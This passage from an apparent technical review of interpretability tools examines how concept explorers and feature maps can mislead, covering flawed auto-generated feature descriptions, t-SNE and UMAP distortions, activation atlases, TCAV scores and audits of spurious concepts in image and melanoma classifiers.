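The clearest example is a group in Concept Explorer that Marcílio-Jr and Eler label "Markers". They list 21 of its features, and at least 16 have descriptions that mention double angle brackets. GPT-5-mini described feature 16758, for example, as responding to words in such brackets whatever the words mean. But its prompt used double angle brackets to mark the token on which the feature was active, and GPT-5-mini seems to have mistaken this markup for part of the text.

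The mistake probably grouped unrelated features. GPT-5-mini described feature 19336 as detecting a bracketed full stop used to disguise web addresses. Without the brackets, this looks like a feature for ordinary full stops in web addresses, and would belong with the punctuation features elsewhere on the map. Feature 13962 apparently responds to small function words and parts of numbers. Some web pages contain double angle brackets, so a few descriptions could be right. Marcílio-Jr and Eler could check this by describing the features again with a different marker and seeing which still form a group.

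The superhero example in ConceptViz shows that descriptions can also separate features that are active on the same words. A user found feature 6610 in layer 11, described as "references to superhero characters and their narratives", then selected names such as Superman and Batman in a test passage and asked for other features active on them. Three of these lay in distant clusters labelled "technical", "medical" and "scientific". Another, feature 9638, lay close to feature 6610 and responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not to Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong.

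The user took the distant labels as a sign that the three features had little to do with superheroes. The passages that most activated feature 12945 had no common theme when the user examined them, which supports the decision in that case. But distance on the map can't distinguish an irrelevant feature from one with a bad description. All of these features were active on the same names, which the program detected by running the model, not from the map.

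Even a meaningless feature gets a description and a place on the map. Kim and colleagues sorted the 16,384 features of one Gemma-2-9b layer by how well their descriptions fitted. Three experts each labelled about a hundred features in full, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. It found that 45–51% of the features were well explained and 43–46% were active on passages with no coherent pattern. These figures are rough, because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a reference set that the researchers made. Even so, a large part of such a map could consist of points whose position means little.

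Changing the explainer, the program that writes the descriptions, also changes the map. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, studied a small model trained only on Python code. The usual explainers gave its neurons labels such as "snippets of code". An explainer they wrote for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". A map based on these labels would have spread out many neurons that a map based on the usual labels would have grouped together.

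Human experts also give many different features the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features of Gemma-2-2b and the small model Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The experts had labelled 101 features "plural nouns", but their notes show that some of these were active mainly in algebra or scientific texts, while others predicted words such as "are" and "were". A map based on the labels would put all 101 features at the same point.

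McCann measures the lost information in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to be at least as repetitive as human labels, but this is doubtful for Concept Explorer, because the human labels averaged three words, while GPT-5-mini often wrote thirty or more. Its descriptions are rarely identical, though many differ only in wording. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list 17 punctuation features, most of which GPT-5-mini described as marking the end of a sentence. The map shows this similarity but doesn't explain why the model would have so many such features.

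Conversely, a text map could separate features that have similar directions. The features for "sta" and "state" are similar enough in direction for Kim and colleagues' program to pair them. Its default threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.40, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Yet accurate descriptions of the two features could be far apart on a text map, because one would describe a string of letters and the other a word for a country or a condition.

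### Placing features by direction instead

Features can also be compared by their directions. Yan and colleagues' SAE Semantic Explorer uses descriptions to choose features but directions to arrange them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for using the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's, because the pressure for sparsity can give two features similar encoder weights even if they differ in meaning.

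*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors means only that the features write to the residual stream in similar directions. They may be active on different tokens and may not influence each other. To find which features occur together, a user has to compare their activations on text, as ConceptViz does when it looks for other features active on "Superman".

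Text maps are easier to search by concept because a query and a description are both text, whereas a typed word has no direction in the autoencoder until someone finds a feature for it. Two recent methods, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) and *SAEExplainer* (2026), may bring descriptions closer to the model's geometry. Both train a language model to describe a feature from its direction, without showing it the passages that activate the feature. SAEExplainer also uses the feature's activations during training to reward better descriptions. Leaving out the passages would avoid confusion over their markup, but distances on a map would still depend on how the language model worded its descriptions.

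Another option is to leave poorly described features off the map. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does this for the part of Gemma 3 that processes images. It maps a feature only if its best description passes two tests, one of which checks whether images generated from the description activate the feature. The remaining points are more trustworthy, but a region may be empty only because the explainer failed to describe the features there.

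### From the whole corpus to one token

Tools for language models show data at three levels. At the corpus level, the user sees all the features of a layer and, in Neuronpedia, how often each is active. At the text-segment level, the user reads passages that activate one feature. At the token level, the user sees which words in a passage activate the feature and how strongly.

*VisualScratchpad* (2026) offers similar levels for models that answer questions about images. A user can browse clusters of features, see which are active for a particular image and question, and change their activations. It leaves out features that are active very often and strongly, on the grounds that they are more likely to be generic or mixed.

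Language models have no direct equivalent of the class level. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and few people want to study these one at a time. ConceptViz replaces the class with a concept that the user types, and Concept Explorer replaces it with categories that an analyst assigns while looking at the map. Neither the concepts nor the categories are outputs of the model, so a feature in the category "plants" does not necessarily make the model write about plants.

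The list of tokens that a feature promotes is closer to a class. ConceptViz calculates it by multiplying the feature's direction by W_U, the matrix that turns the model's final list of numbers into token scores:

token scores = W_U vᵢ

For feature 983, the list included "plant", "plants" and "planted". The calculation ignores later layers, so it gives only the feature's direct effect on the output. This is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model, but feature 983 is in layer 4, and more than 20 later layers can change its effect.

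SAEfarer studies a classifier of news articles, so it can keep real classes. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the program ranks features by the share of their activating articles that have both. For example, choosing "Business" as the prediction and "Sci/Tech" as the truth brings up features associated with that mistake. A feature active on only three articles can reach the top if the classifier makes that mistake on two of them, so the ranking is most useful alongside the activation rate in the same table.

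## Drawing the concept space without misleading the reader

A concept space usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a screen has two, so any drawing omits most of the information. The simplest method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the two straight directions along which the items vary most. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to embeddings of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. The two directions held 6.6% of the variation, and the resulting plot was a blur. On the same paragraphs, UMAP and an older algorithm, t-SNE, produced clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

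Those clusters matched real topics, which helps explain why so many explorers use UMAP. But both algorithms can create false clusters and hide real ones.

### What t-SNE and UMAP keep

Both algorithms try to keep each item next to its nearest neighbours. t-SNE first turns the distances d in the original space into weights, which say how much item j counts as a neighbour of item i:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₘ exp(−dᵢₘ²/2σᵢ²)

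The program chooses the width σᵢ separately for each item, so that every item has roughly the same number of neighbours that count. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, and 30 is a common default. The program then computes corresponding weights qᵢⱼ from the distances on the map and moves the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), where pᵢⱼ combines the weights from i to j and from j to i.

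True neighbours that end up far apart on the map add a lot to this sum. Pairs with pᵢⱼ near zero add almost nothing, so the sum barely depends on whether two distant groups are the right distance apart. Because σᵢ adapts to each item, a tight group and a loose group with equally many items can appear about the same size on the map.

UMAP uses the same principle. de Bodt and colleagues describe both algorithms as systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters more compact. On their maps of human genotypes, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a polysemantic neuron's position could reflect only one of its meanings.

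*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that readers also can't tell from a t-SNE map how strongly the data is clustered. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction above by the same factor, so the weights don't change. The silhouette score, a measure of clustering strength, is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to an item's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If two groups of features have distances of 1 within a group and 3 between groups, the score is 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10 and about 10.4 and lowers the score to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps as before.

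UMAP doesn't have this property exactly. But when Bergam and colleagues ran it on a real cell dataset and on a version with much weaker clusters, the two maps looked alike except for the positions of the clusters.

Maps of feature directions may be especially prone to this problem. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is 2 minus twice their similarity, so most squared distances fall between 1.96 and 2.04. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE and UMAP each produced strikingly different pictures depending on the changes. The researchers chose the changes to get those pictures, and real features also have some close neighbours that constrain the map. Still, the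 distances between unrelated features vary so little that their arrangement on the map deserves little trust.

### How large the distortion is

*Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings* (Han, 2026) counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are still among its ten nearest on the map. For 1,233 images of tumour tissue, t-SNE kept 6.0 on average, UMAP 4.1 and PCA 0.4.

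Maps of larger collections keep fewer of each point's nearest neighbours. On 60,000 handwritten digits, t-SNE kept about 3.7 of the ten nearest, and UMAP kept between 0.6 and 1.5 depending on its settings. On a million text passages, t-SNE kept about 2.5. Many maps of sparse-autoencoder features have tens of thousands of points, so most of the neighbours a user sees around a feature may well be wrong. The loss isn't random, either. In tests on images of digits and clothing, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP places some pairs of close neighbours very far apart.

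Long distances are even harder to preserve. For each item, Han also divided the others into a nearer half and a farther half, and measured how often an item fell in the same half on the map as in the data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a sample of 1,999 digits, t-SNE matched the data 59% of the time and PCA 66%. PCA is often better for the overall layout, but on a set of grocery purchases, t-SNE did better at both short and long range.

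Neighbour counts can also miss a serious distortion. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat square, so the data had no clusters. PCA reproduced the square, but t-SNE broke it into clumps separated by gaps. Two common quality scores, one based on neighbours and one on distances, were nearly the same for both maps.

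Their own measure, the Gap Index, looks at the empty space. It divides the map into triangles with the points as corners, then compares each triangle's share of the total area with the share of the triangle that the same three items form in the original space:

deformation = (share on map − share in original) / the larger of the two

A triangle that covers 4% of the map but 1% of the original area has a deformation of 0.75, which indicates that the map has stretched a gap. The index averages the sizes of these deformations, giving larger triangles more weight. When Ros and colleagues pulled the points of another map into clumps, the index rose from 0.44 to 0.75 while most other scores barely changed. The index may be less useful for concept spaces, because all the triangles can have similar areas in very high dimensions. In that case, the index mostly reflects how crowded the map is.

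Even so, people often read these maps for the relations between clusters. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and describes the practice as increasingly common.

### Drawing averages instead of points

The activation atlas of InceptionV1 replaces a cloud of a million activation records with a grid of pictures. Each picture represents the average of the records in its cell. To draw it, the program adjusts an image step by step until the image produces activations in the same direction as that average. Cells can be larger where there are more records. The program assigns each cell a class label using a linear estimate like the one used in TCAV.

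The pictures make the map much easier to read than dots would. In the layer mixed4c, a reader can follow a path from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Such paths are smooth on the flat map, but Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) caution in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* that they don't necessarily know how the paths run in the original space.

The 2019 article lists several other limits:

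- The atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled images. A hundred thousand records were often enough, but they have to come from the kind of images the user cares about.
- UMAP's settings can change the result considerably, and t-SNE could give a different one.
- A badly chosen cell size can hide important patterns in the averages.
- Atlases of two layers don't line up, so similar patterns appear in unrelated places. Atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare for much the same reason.
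- The atlas doesn't show how the network combines simpler patterns into an activation.

The averaging creates a further risk. If UMAP puts two unlike groups of records in the same cell, their average may be a pattern that the network never produces, and the program will still draw one picture for it. Clustering in the original space would make this less likely. The atlas's makers tried k-means and other methods but found the pictures subjectively worse. That is a weak reason to prefer the grid, though they also wanted a map that users could zoom into.

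"Activation Atlas" uses its atlas well in one respect, as a source of guesses. In a comparison of the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Ten patches found this way, each tested on 1,000 images, changed the answer to the intended class in about two cases out of five.

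ConceptExplainer deals with crowding differently, by replacing the point cloud with a hexagonal grid. Nothing overlaps, so every item is visible and easy to click. But distance means less in the grid. When two items would fall in the same cell, one has to move, and adjacent cells look equally close whether their contents are nearly identical or merely the nearest available. The grid also removes gaps between items, whether or not those gaps reflect real differences. This is a reasonable tradeoff for ConceptExplainer, which records only whether two concepts share a cluster and so has no finer distances to show.

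### Drawing overlaps: SAE Semantic Explorer

SAE Semantic Explorer, released in November 2025, sets a second kind of drawing beside UMAP. Yan and colleagues first reduce the 65,000 features per layer to those that match a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. By default, a feature qualifies if its written description has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a concept. The program then builds a ball mapper graph from the directions of these features:

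1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick a feature as the centre of a ball, which contains every feature within that radius. Keep adding balls until they cover all the features.
3. Draw each ball as a node.
4. Connect two nodes if their balls have a feature in common.

Suppose five features lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 (invented numbers). With a radius of 1, balls centred on 0, 2 and 5 cover them all. The first two share the feature at 1, so the graph has one connected pair and one separate node. With a radius of 3, balls centred on 0 and 5 are enough, and they share the feature at 2, so the graph no longer shows a separate group.

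The graph avoids UMAP's distortion because the program measures distances before flattening the data, but the choice of radius can still create or remove a gap. By default, the program estimates a radius from the distribution of all pairwise distances, then shrinks it by a tenth at a time until no ball holds more than five features. Node size is therefore a poor guide to how common a concept is. One layout places each node at the average UMAP position of its features, so only the connections in that layout are independent of UMAP.

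In one example, three features related to "music album" share a node. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorts the distance between them. Someone using only the UMAP view could have missed the connection.

Yan and colleagues also compared layers. For the everyday concepts, UMAP showed one dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle and a more connected structure near the end. They suggest that the model moves from broad representations to specialised ones and then integrates them. However, the ball mapper graph showed many small clusters in the middle layers instead of two, so the number of clusters depends on the drawing method. Each layer also has its own autoencoder and descriptions, so different features qualify in different layers. The three-stage account is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring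 distances in the original space.

Some observations are more reliable because both views agree. Features for food and for electronic devices are mixed in layer 0 and more clearly separate in layer 25. Searches for "fox" return features described as "Fox News" across layers, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour in the same node. A television channel has little to do with wolves, so these features may respond to the word "fox" more generally than their descriptions suggest.

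A path through the graph, such as the one Yan and colleagues follow from mathematics to computer science, needs more caution to interpret. Each step joins overlapping balls, but a long enough chain of small steps can connect features that have nothing in common.

### Checking a map

To test any of these maps, a user can take a random sample of items, plus any items they plan to draw conclusions about. For each one, they list the ten nearest items on the map and the ten nearest in the original space, by the distance measure used to build the map, and count how many appear on both lists. They then redraw the map with other random seeds and settings and count again.

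The following numbers are invented, for four features on a map of 16,384:

| Feature | Kept with seed 1 | Kept with seed 2 | Kept with seed 3 | The same neighbours kept all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Full stops | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Music albums | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Words beginning with "sta" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4.75 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

A random map of this size would keep about 0.006 neighbours per feature, so this one is informative. But even on the first map, on average more than half of the neighbours a user sees are wrong. The neighbourhood of "dog breeds" is worth exploring, but the position of the "sta" feature is uninformative. A random map of only 200 items would keep about 0.5 neighbours per feature, so chance matters more in tools that show a small selection.

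The last column is there because neighbours can change between runs even when the average is stable. In Han's repeated t-SNE runs on digits, the share of neighbours kept varied by only 0.0005, but they may not have been the same neighbours each time. The score for the overall layout varied far more, by 0.038. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), one UMAP run split a group of nerve fibres with points from another group, but a second run with the same settings did not.

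For a map of written descriptions, such as Concept Explorer's, the original space is the space of description embeddings. A good score shows that the map is faithful to the descriptions, but the descriptions may still misrepresent the model.

A map that passes is a good guide to where to look next. A user can open a feature's neighbours, investigate an unexpected group or pick two regions to compare. De Bodt and colleagues treat such maps as a source of hypotheses, and advise against running a clustering algorithm on the map positions because the clusters would also reflect the map's distortions.

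Cluster sizes, gap widths, distances between far-apart regions and the absence of outliers in a plot don't support conclusions by themselves. Bergam and colleagues took 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay apart from the rest in the original space. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them separate. An unusual concept could likewise appear in the middle of a cluster.

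To check whether a gap between groups is real, the user has to compare the original distances within each group with those between the groups, for instance with the silhouette score. A low score means that the algorithm produced the wide white space on the screen. The groups may still be distinct, because a point's nearest neighbours can belong mostly to its own group even when the distances within and between groups hardly differ.

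## Reading a model at the level of the whole dataset, a class and a single input

Researchers have used concept explorers to make claims about whole datasets, single classes and single photographs, and the strength of their evidence varies widely. Some claims are observations, which describe what someone saw in the images. Others are correlations, which link a concept to an output across many images. Showing that a concept causes an output requires changing the concept and finding that the output changes too. TCAV scores fall between a correlation and a causal test. They estimate how a tiny step along a concept's direction would change the output, without adding the concept to an image or removing it.

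### The whole dataset

On NeuroCartography's map of InceptionV1, the watermark neurons lie far from all the others. Park and colleagues found that the closest neighbours of one, neuron 337 in layer mixed5b, were also watermark neurons, in the same layer and in two earlier ones. Three more neurons in mixed5b share a group with neuron 337. The map and the groups agree here but are only partly independent, because their different calculations both start from each neuron's top 200 images.

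These neurons have been observed to respond to watermarks, but the explanation for their isolation is untested. Park and colleagues attribute the isolation to the variety of pictures that carry watermarks, which makes these neurons respond together but seldom alongside the neurons for any particular subject. This is plausible, but the top-200 lists may also exaggerate the isolation, because a picture of a dog behind a large watermark is unlikely to be among the 200 that most excite a dog neuron.

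An isolated concept can still affect the network's answers. In ResNet50v2, Dreyer and colleagues found a watermark neuron that was highly relevant for the classes "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". A neuron's relevance is its share of a class's output, which concept relevance propagation calculates by tracing the output back through the layers. A map based on which neurons respond together could not have revealed this relevance, though the result comes from another network and may not hold for InceptionV1.

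Huang and colleagues present their findings through an imaginary non-expert using ConceptExplainer, but the results come from real runs on GoogLeNet. On a t-SNE map of classes, the user notices a large circle representing seven kinds of vehicle: fire engine, police van, school bus, jeep, cab, ambulance and beach wagon. Windows are the highest-ranked concept linking them, and car sides also rank high. The user is surprised that both outrank wheels and headlights. The paper lists wheels as influential but later describes them as "not chosen". They probably have some influence but rank lower.

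The ranking uses TCAV scores, which measure how consistently a concept raises the output, not by how much. It therefore does not show that windows matter more to GoogLeNet than wheels do. Many patches of car sides also presumably include a wheel, so some of the wheels' influence may count towards car sides. Headlights may never have formed their own cluster, since the program makes only ten per class. The finding also covers only seven of the 1,000 classes.

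Urban backgrounds were influential for the vehicles as a group but not for jeeps. The user looked through the jeep photographs and found deserts and woodland but no city streets. This could explain the exception, but the user did not test the explanation on the network.

### One class

In ConceptExplainer, the two most influential concepts in one cluster come from the classes "zebra" and "lionfish", and both show stripes. For zebras, the three highest-ranked concepts are all stripe patterns, while deserts and grassland rank lower. Huang and colleagues conclude that GoogLeNet has learned to recognise both animals by their stripes.

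The TCAV scores support this conclusion for each class separately, but only in the one layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues list lionfish among the ImageNet classes for which at least one concept's score is inconsistent across layers, so the analysis is worth repeating in other layers. The link between the two animals is weaker evidence because it shows only that the layer mixed4c represents the two sets of patches similarly. Later layers could still process them differently, as with the zebra and the striped boarfish.

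NeuroCartography's concept cascade from the "dog face" group in mixed4c gives more direct evidence for a shared pathway. The cascade led to another dog-face group in mixed4d and then to more specific groups in mixed4e, such as furry dog faces for the Maltese and the toy poodle, and black or brown dogs with white markings for the beagle and the Appenzeller. A group for bear faces also responded, so the pathway is not exclusive to dogs.

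Park and colleagues changed the activations directly, so this is a tested cause inside the network, although no photograph produces the activations they used. The last step, from these groups to the breed names, is only a correlation, because NeuroCartography links groups to classes by how active the groups' neurons are. Testing whether the breeds depend on the shared group would require switching it off and measuring the accuracy for each breed.

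The concepts for "tiger cat", a class of striped domestic cats, made much less sense. Most had a negative influence on the class, and many were patches with no common theme. The most negative concept was tiger stripes. Huang and colleagues infer that GoogLeNet hasn't learned a sensible concept of a tiger cat. But the class-level results alone can't show whether the incoherent patches come from the model, the clustering or the photographs that went into it.

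### One photograph

The network predicted "tiger" for eleven individual photographs labeled "tiger cat", and all eleven appear to show tigers, so the labels were wrong. This evidence is observational but strong, since anyone can check it by looking at the pictures.

It also suggests a better explanation for the negative influence of tiger stripes. If the stripe patches came from pictures of tigers, more of the concept should make an image look more like a tiger and less like a tiger cat, so a good classifier would lower its score for tiger cat. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the negative influence to the small size of the tigers in the mislabelled pictures, which would make the stripes hard to detect. That might explain a weak influence but not a negative one. Removing the mislabelled pictures and extracting the concepts again would test the better explanation.

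In another photograph, GoogLeNet misclassified zebras as a llama. The zebras were very small, and the concepts present were mainly backgrounds such as grass and sky. Huang and colleagues think the network relied on these backgrounds because it detected no stripes, and they saw similar errors in several other images. This is only a correlation across a few images, so the background may have made "llama" a more likely answer, or the zebras may have been too small to recognise on any background. Enlarging the zebras and replacing the background, one at a time, would distinguish between these explanations.

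ConceptExplainer can also compare the concepts of two classes for one photograph. When the network called a police van an ambulance, the ambulance concepts had slightly higher influence scores, which Huang and colleagues take as the reason for the error. These scores are too crude to support that conclusion, because a concept's sensitivity measures how the output would respond to slightly more of the concept, not how much the concept contributed to the answer. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that a concept with a high sensitivity may raise a prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

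Participants in ConceptExplainer's user study had this difficulty. One asked why the network misclassified some tiger cats even though their concepts had a strong positive influence. Another asked why it correctly classified cabs whose concepts all had a negative influence. Both results are possible. More of a concept can raise the score for "tiger cat" but raise the score for "tiger" by more, and a photograph can already have a high score for "cab" even if slightly more of the window concept would lower it.

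### Auditing the class "ox"

SemanticLens starts from a list of what the network should and should not use. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues wrote down valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones, such as palm trees, carts and Indian people, which occur with oxen in the photographs but are not part of the animal. Each neuron, with embedding ϑ, then gets a score for each list:

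a_valid = max [s(ϑᵥ, ϑ) − s(ϑ_null, ϑ)], over the valid descriptions v

a_spurious = the same, over the spurious descriptions

As in a SemanticLens search, s is cosine similarity and ϑ_null is the embedding of an empty description. A neuron that matches "cart" but none of the valid descriptions would have a positive spurious score and a negative valid one. Dreyer and colleagues also calculated each neuron's relevance to "ox" and ignored neurons whose relevance stayed below 2.8% on every test image.

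In ResNet50v2, the remaining neurons included some for horns and fur, but also some for Indian people, palm trees and carts. In VGG-16, the audit found neurons for carts and savanna but none for palm trees. So far, the audit has produced labels and relevance scores, and both could be wrong.

The researchers then tested the networks on pictures from an image generator meant to show only the spurious concepts. They compared the "ox" outputs for these pictures with those for real photographs of oxen, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph gets a higher output than a randomly chosen generated picture. In ResNet50v2, the AUC was above 0.98 for pictures of Indian people, palm trees or carts alone. It fell to 0.91 for pictures that combined all three, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of them. Palm trees alone therefore rarely raise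 the "ox" output to the level of a real ox photograph, but they may contribute when other parts of the scene also suggest an ox.

The comparison with VGG-16 is the best evidence for the role of palm trees. For a man pulling a cart in a savanna, the AUC was below 0.9 in both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, ResNet50v2 responded much more strongly than VGG-16, as expected from the audit.

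This comes close to a causal test, but the generated pictures differ from the ox photographs in many ways besides the concepts being tested. The image generator may also have learned that carts and oxen go together and drawn something ox-like in front of the cart. Adding a palm tree to a fixed set of pictures would be a cleaner test.

Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more ImageNet classes in ResNet50v2 and found spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". They identified these concepts from labels and relevance scores but did not test whether the concepts caused the predictions. The claim that no class was fully aligned is also less striking than it sounds, because most classes had only about 15 valid descriptions, and a relevant neuron that matched none of them would count against the class even if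 it detected a legitimate part of the object. The individual examples are more informative, especially the steel drum, which could point to a fairness problem.

### Checking a melanoma classifier against the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, irregular border, varied colour, large diameter and evolving (changing over time). Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to separate melanomas from everything else in magnified skin photographs from the public ISIC 2019 dataset. They then checked whether the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer corresponded to the rule.

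They embedded the neurons with WhyLesionCLIP, using 20 example images for each. For each letter of the rule they wrote a list of phrases, such as "ragged border" for B and "blue-white veil" for C. A single photograph can't show change over time, so for E they mostly used visible signs such as bleeding or a crusty surface. They also listed things that should not affect a diagnosis, such as hair, rulers, plasters, red skin and pen marks.

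The network had neurons for several legitimate signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and regular borders for benign spots. It also had neurons for red skin (272), blue plasters (508) and the scale bar of a ruler (403). Red skin and plasters were highly relevant to the answer "other", and scale bars were slightly more relevant to "melanoma" than to "other".

The test set had no melanomas among its pictures with red skin or plasters. A network that classified a picture as "other" whenever it detected a plaster would therefore lose no accuracy on these pictures, and the overall accuracy could not show this reliance on plasters. Such a network would miss a melanoma in a patient with a plaster next to it.

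Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. They pruned the 40 neurons, out of 512, that had spurious labels. Separately, they retrained the network after removing photographs with the artefacts and pasting artefacts onto randomly chosen training images. Both corrections improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The whole test set has 2,533 images, so this gain amounts to at most 35 melanomas, and probably far fewer.

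To measure the effect of the artefacts, the researchers copied rulers and plasters from real test photographs onto clean ones. For red skin, they mixed 30% of a uniform red into the image. Pruning helped only slightly, and the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanomas still fell by over 20% when they added the red tint. Retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to all three artefacts.

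These results are causal evidence, because the researchers changed the artefact and kept the rest of the photograph the same. They also show that finding a spurious neuron does not mean finding everything that carries the same information. The other 472 neurons presumably carried enough information about redness to affect the answer.

A red tint lowered accuracy on non-melanomas, which does not fit the audit. If the network treats red skin as a sign of "other", the tint should have pushed these images towards the correct answer. Accuracy fell possibly because the tint colours the spot as well as the skin around it, and some of the phrases for melanoma describe reds. The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to redness, but not that this sensitivity works in the way the relevance scores suggest.

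### Why the levels can disagree

Even accurate results for individual images can give a misleading picture of the class, depending on how a tool combines them. Suppose a class has 100 images and a program has extracted two concepts, A and B. Slightly more of concept A would strongly raise the class output in 50 images and strongly lower it in the other 50. Concept B has almost no effect, but the effect is positive in 95 images. The sensitivities in this table are invented:

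| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a positive sensitivity | 50, at +0.5 each | 95, at +0.01 each |
| Images with a negative sensitivity | 50, at −0.5 each | 5, at −0.01 each |
| TCAV score | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Smooth score (α-TCAV with α = 10) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 0.009 |
| Average size of the sensitivity, ignoring the sign | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Concept A matters in every image, but it has the TCAV score that Kim and colleagues use for a concept with no relation to the class, so ConceptExplainer would filter it out. The user could not find it in the tool's view of single photographs either, because that view lists only the concepts that pass the filter. Concept B would appear near the top of the list, although it matters 50 times less in each image.

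Wenkmann and Garreau accurately describe a score near 0.5 as "no consistent effect"; "no effect" would be wrong for concept A. The smooth votes that Schnoor and colleagues propose solve half of the problem by bringing concept B down to 0.54, but concept A stays at 0.5 because its strong votes still cancel. Of the measures in the table, only the average size in the last row separates the two concepts correctly, but it hides the direction of the effect.

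Something like concept B occurs in practice. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour had nothing to do with orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. Colour still got a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers, with smaller sensitivities than those for orientation.

Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity, compares an image with a baseline and measures how much of the difference in the prediction lies along the concept's direction. In the simplest version, the baseline is the same image with some of the concept removed from its activations:

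ICS = hₖ(a) − hₖ(a − λv)

Here a is the layer's activations, v is the concept's direction, λ is the amount removed and hₖ is the predicted probability of class k. If removing the concept lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the ICS is 0.3. With a black image as the baseline, colour no longer got a significant score in the test with bars. Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS over a class's images, so the class score has the same units as the score for one image. But opposite effects also cancel in this average, so a concept that raises the probability by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest would score 0.

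SemanticLens has the opposite weakness. Its audit charts show each neuron's highest relevance on any test image, so a neuron that matters in only one odd photograph can look as important for "ox" as one that matters in every ox photograph. Users can find rare faults this way, but they can't see how common those faults are.

A tool's results can also disagree across levels because it measures different things at each level. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against treating the strength of a concept in an image as its importance to the network's prediction for that image. Stripes may be prominent in a photograph even if the network would make the same prediction without them.

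*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) avoids such mismatches by using one quantity throughout, the probability that changing a concept changes the prediction. For a classifier that judges whether a face is young, this probability was relatively high for hair colour across the dataset. The same calculation works for a subgroup or a single face. The probability would be high for concept A if the effects were strong enough to change the answer, and low for concept B. The method requires a model of how the concepts depend on one another. In the paper's example, treating them as independent slightly underestimated the effect.

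### Moving between levels

A user can guard against these problems by taking a claim from one level, such as "GoogLeNet recognises zebras by their stripes", and looking for exceptions at the next.

1. Put the claim in a form that images could contradict. If the network needs stripes, it should do badly on zebras whose stripes are hard to see, and stripes on other objects should raise the output for "zebra".
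2. Look at the photographs and check their labels. Eleven mislabelled tigers were enough to create an apparent weakness in the network.
3. Look for exceptions among the correct answers as well as the errors. The zebras that became a llama fit the claim. A zebra that the network recognises without visible stripes would count against it.
4. Divide the class into subgroups and calculate the scores again. The division can follow something visible, such as the size of the animal or the background.
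5. Return to the class with a narrower claim, count how many images it covers, and see whether it holds for other classes.
6. Change the concept in the images of the subgroup and measure the output, which turns a correlation into a test.

Step 4 can recover a concept that the class score hides. In the following invented example, the class has 100 zebra photographs, and the concept is grassland:

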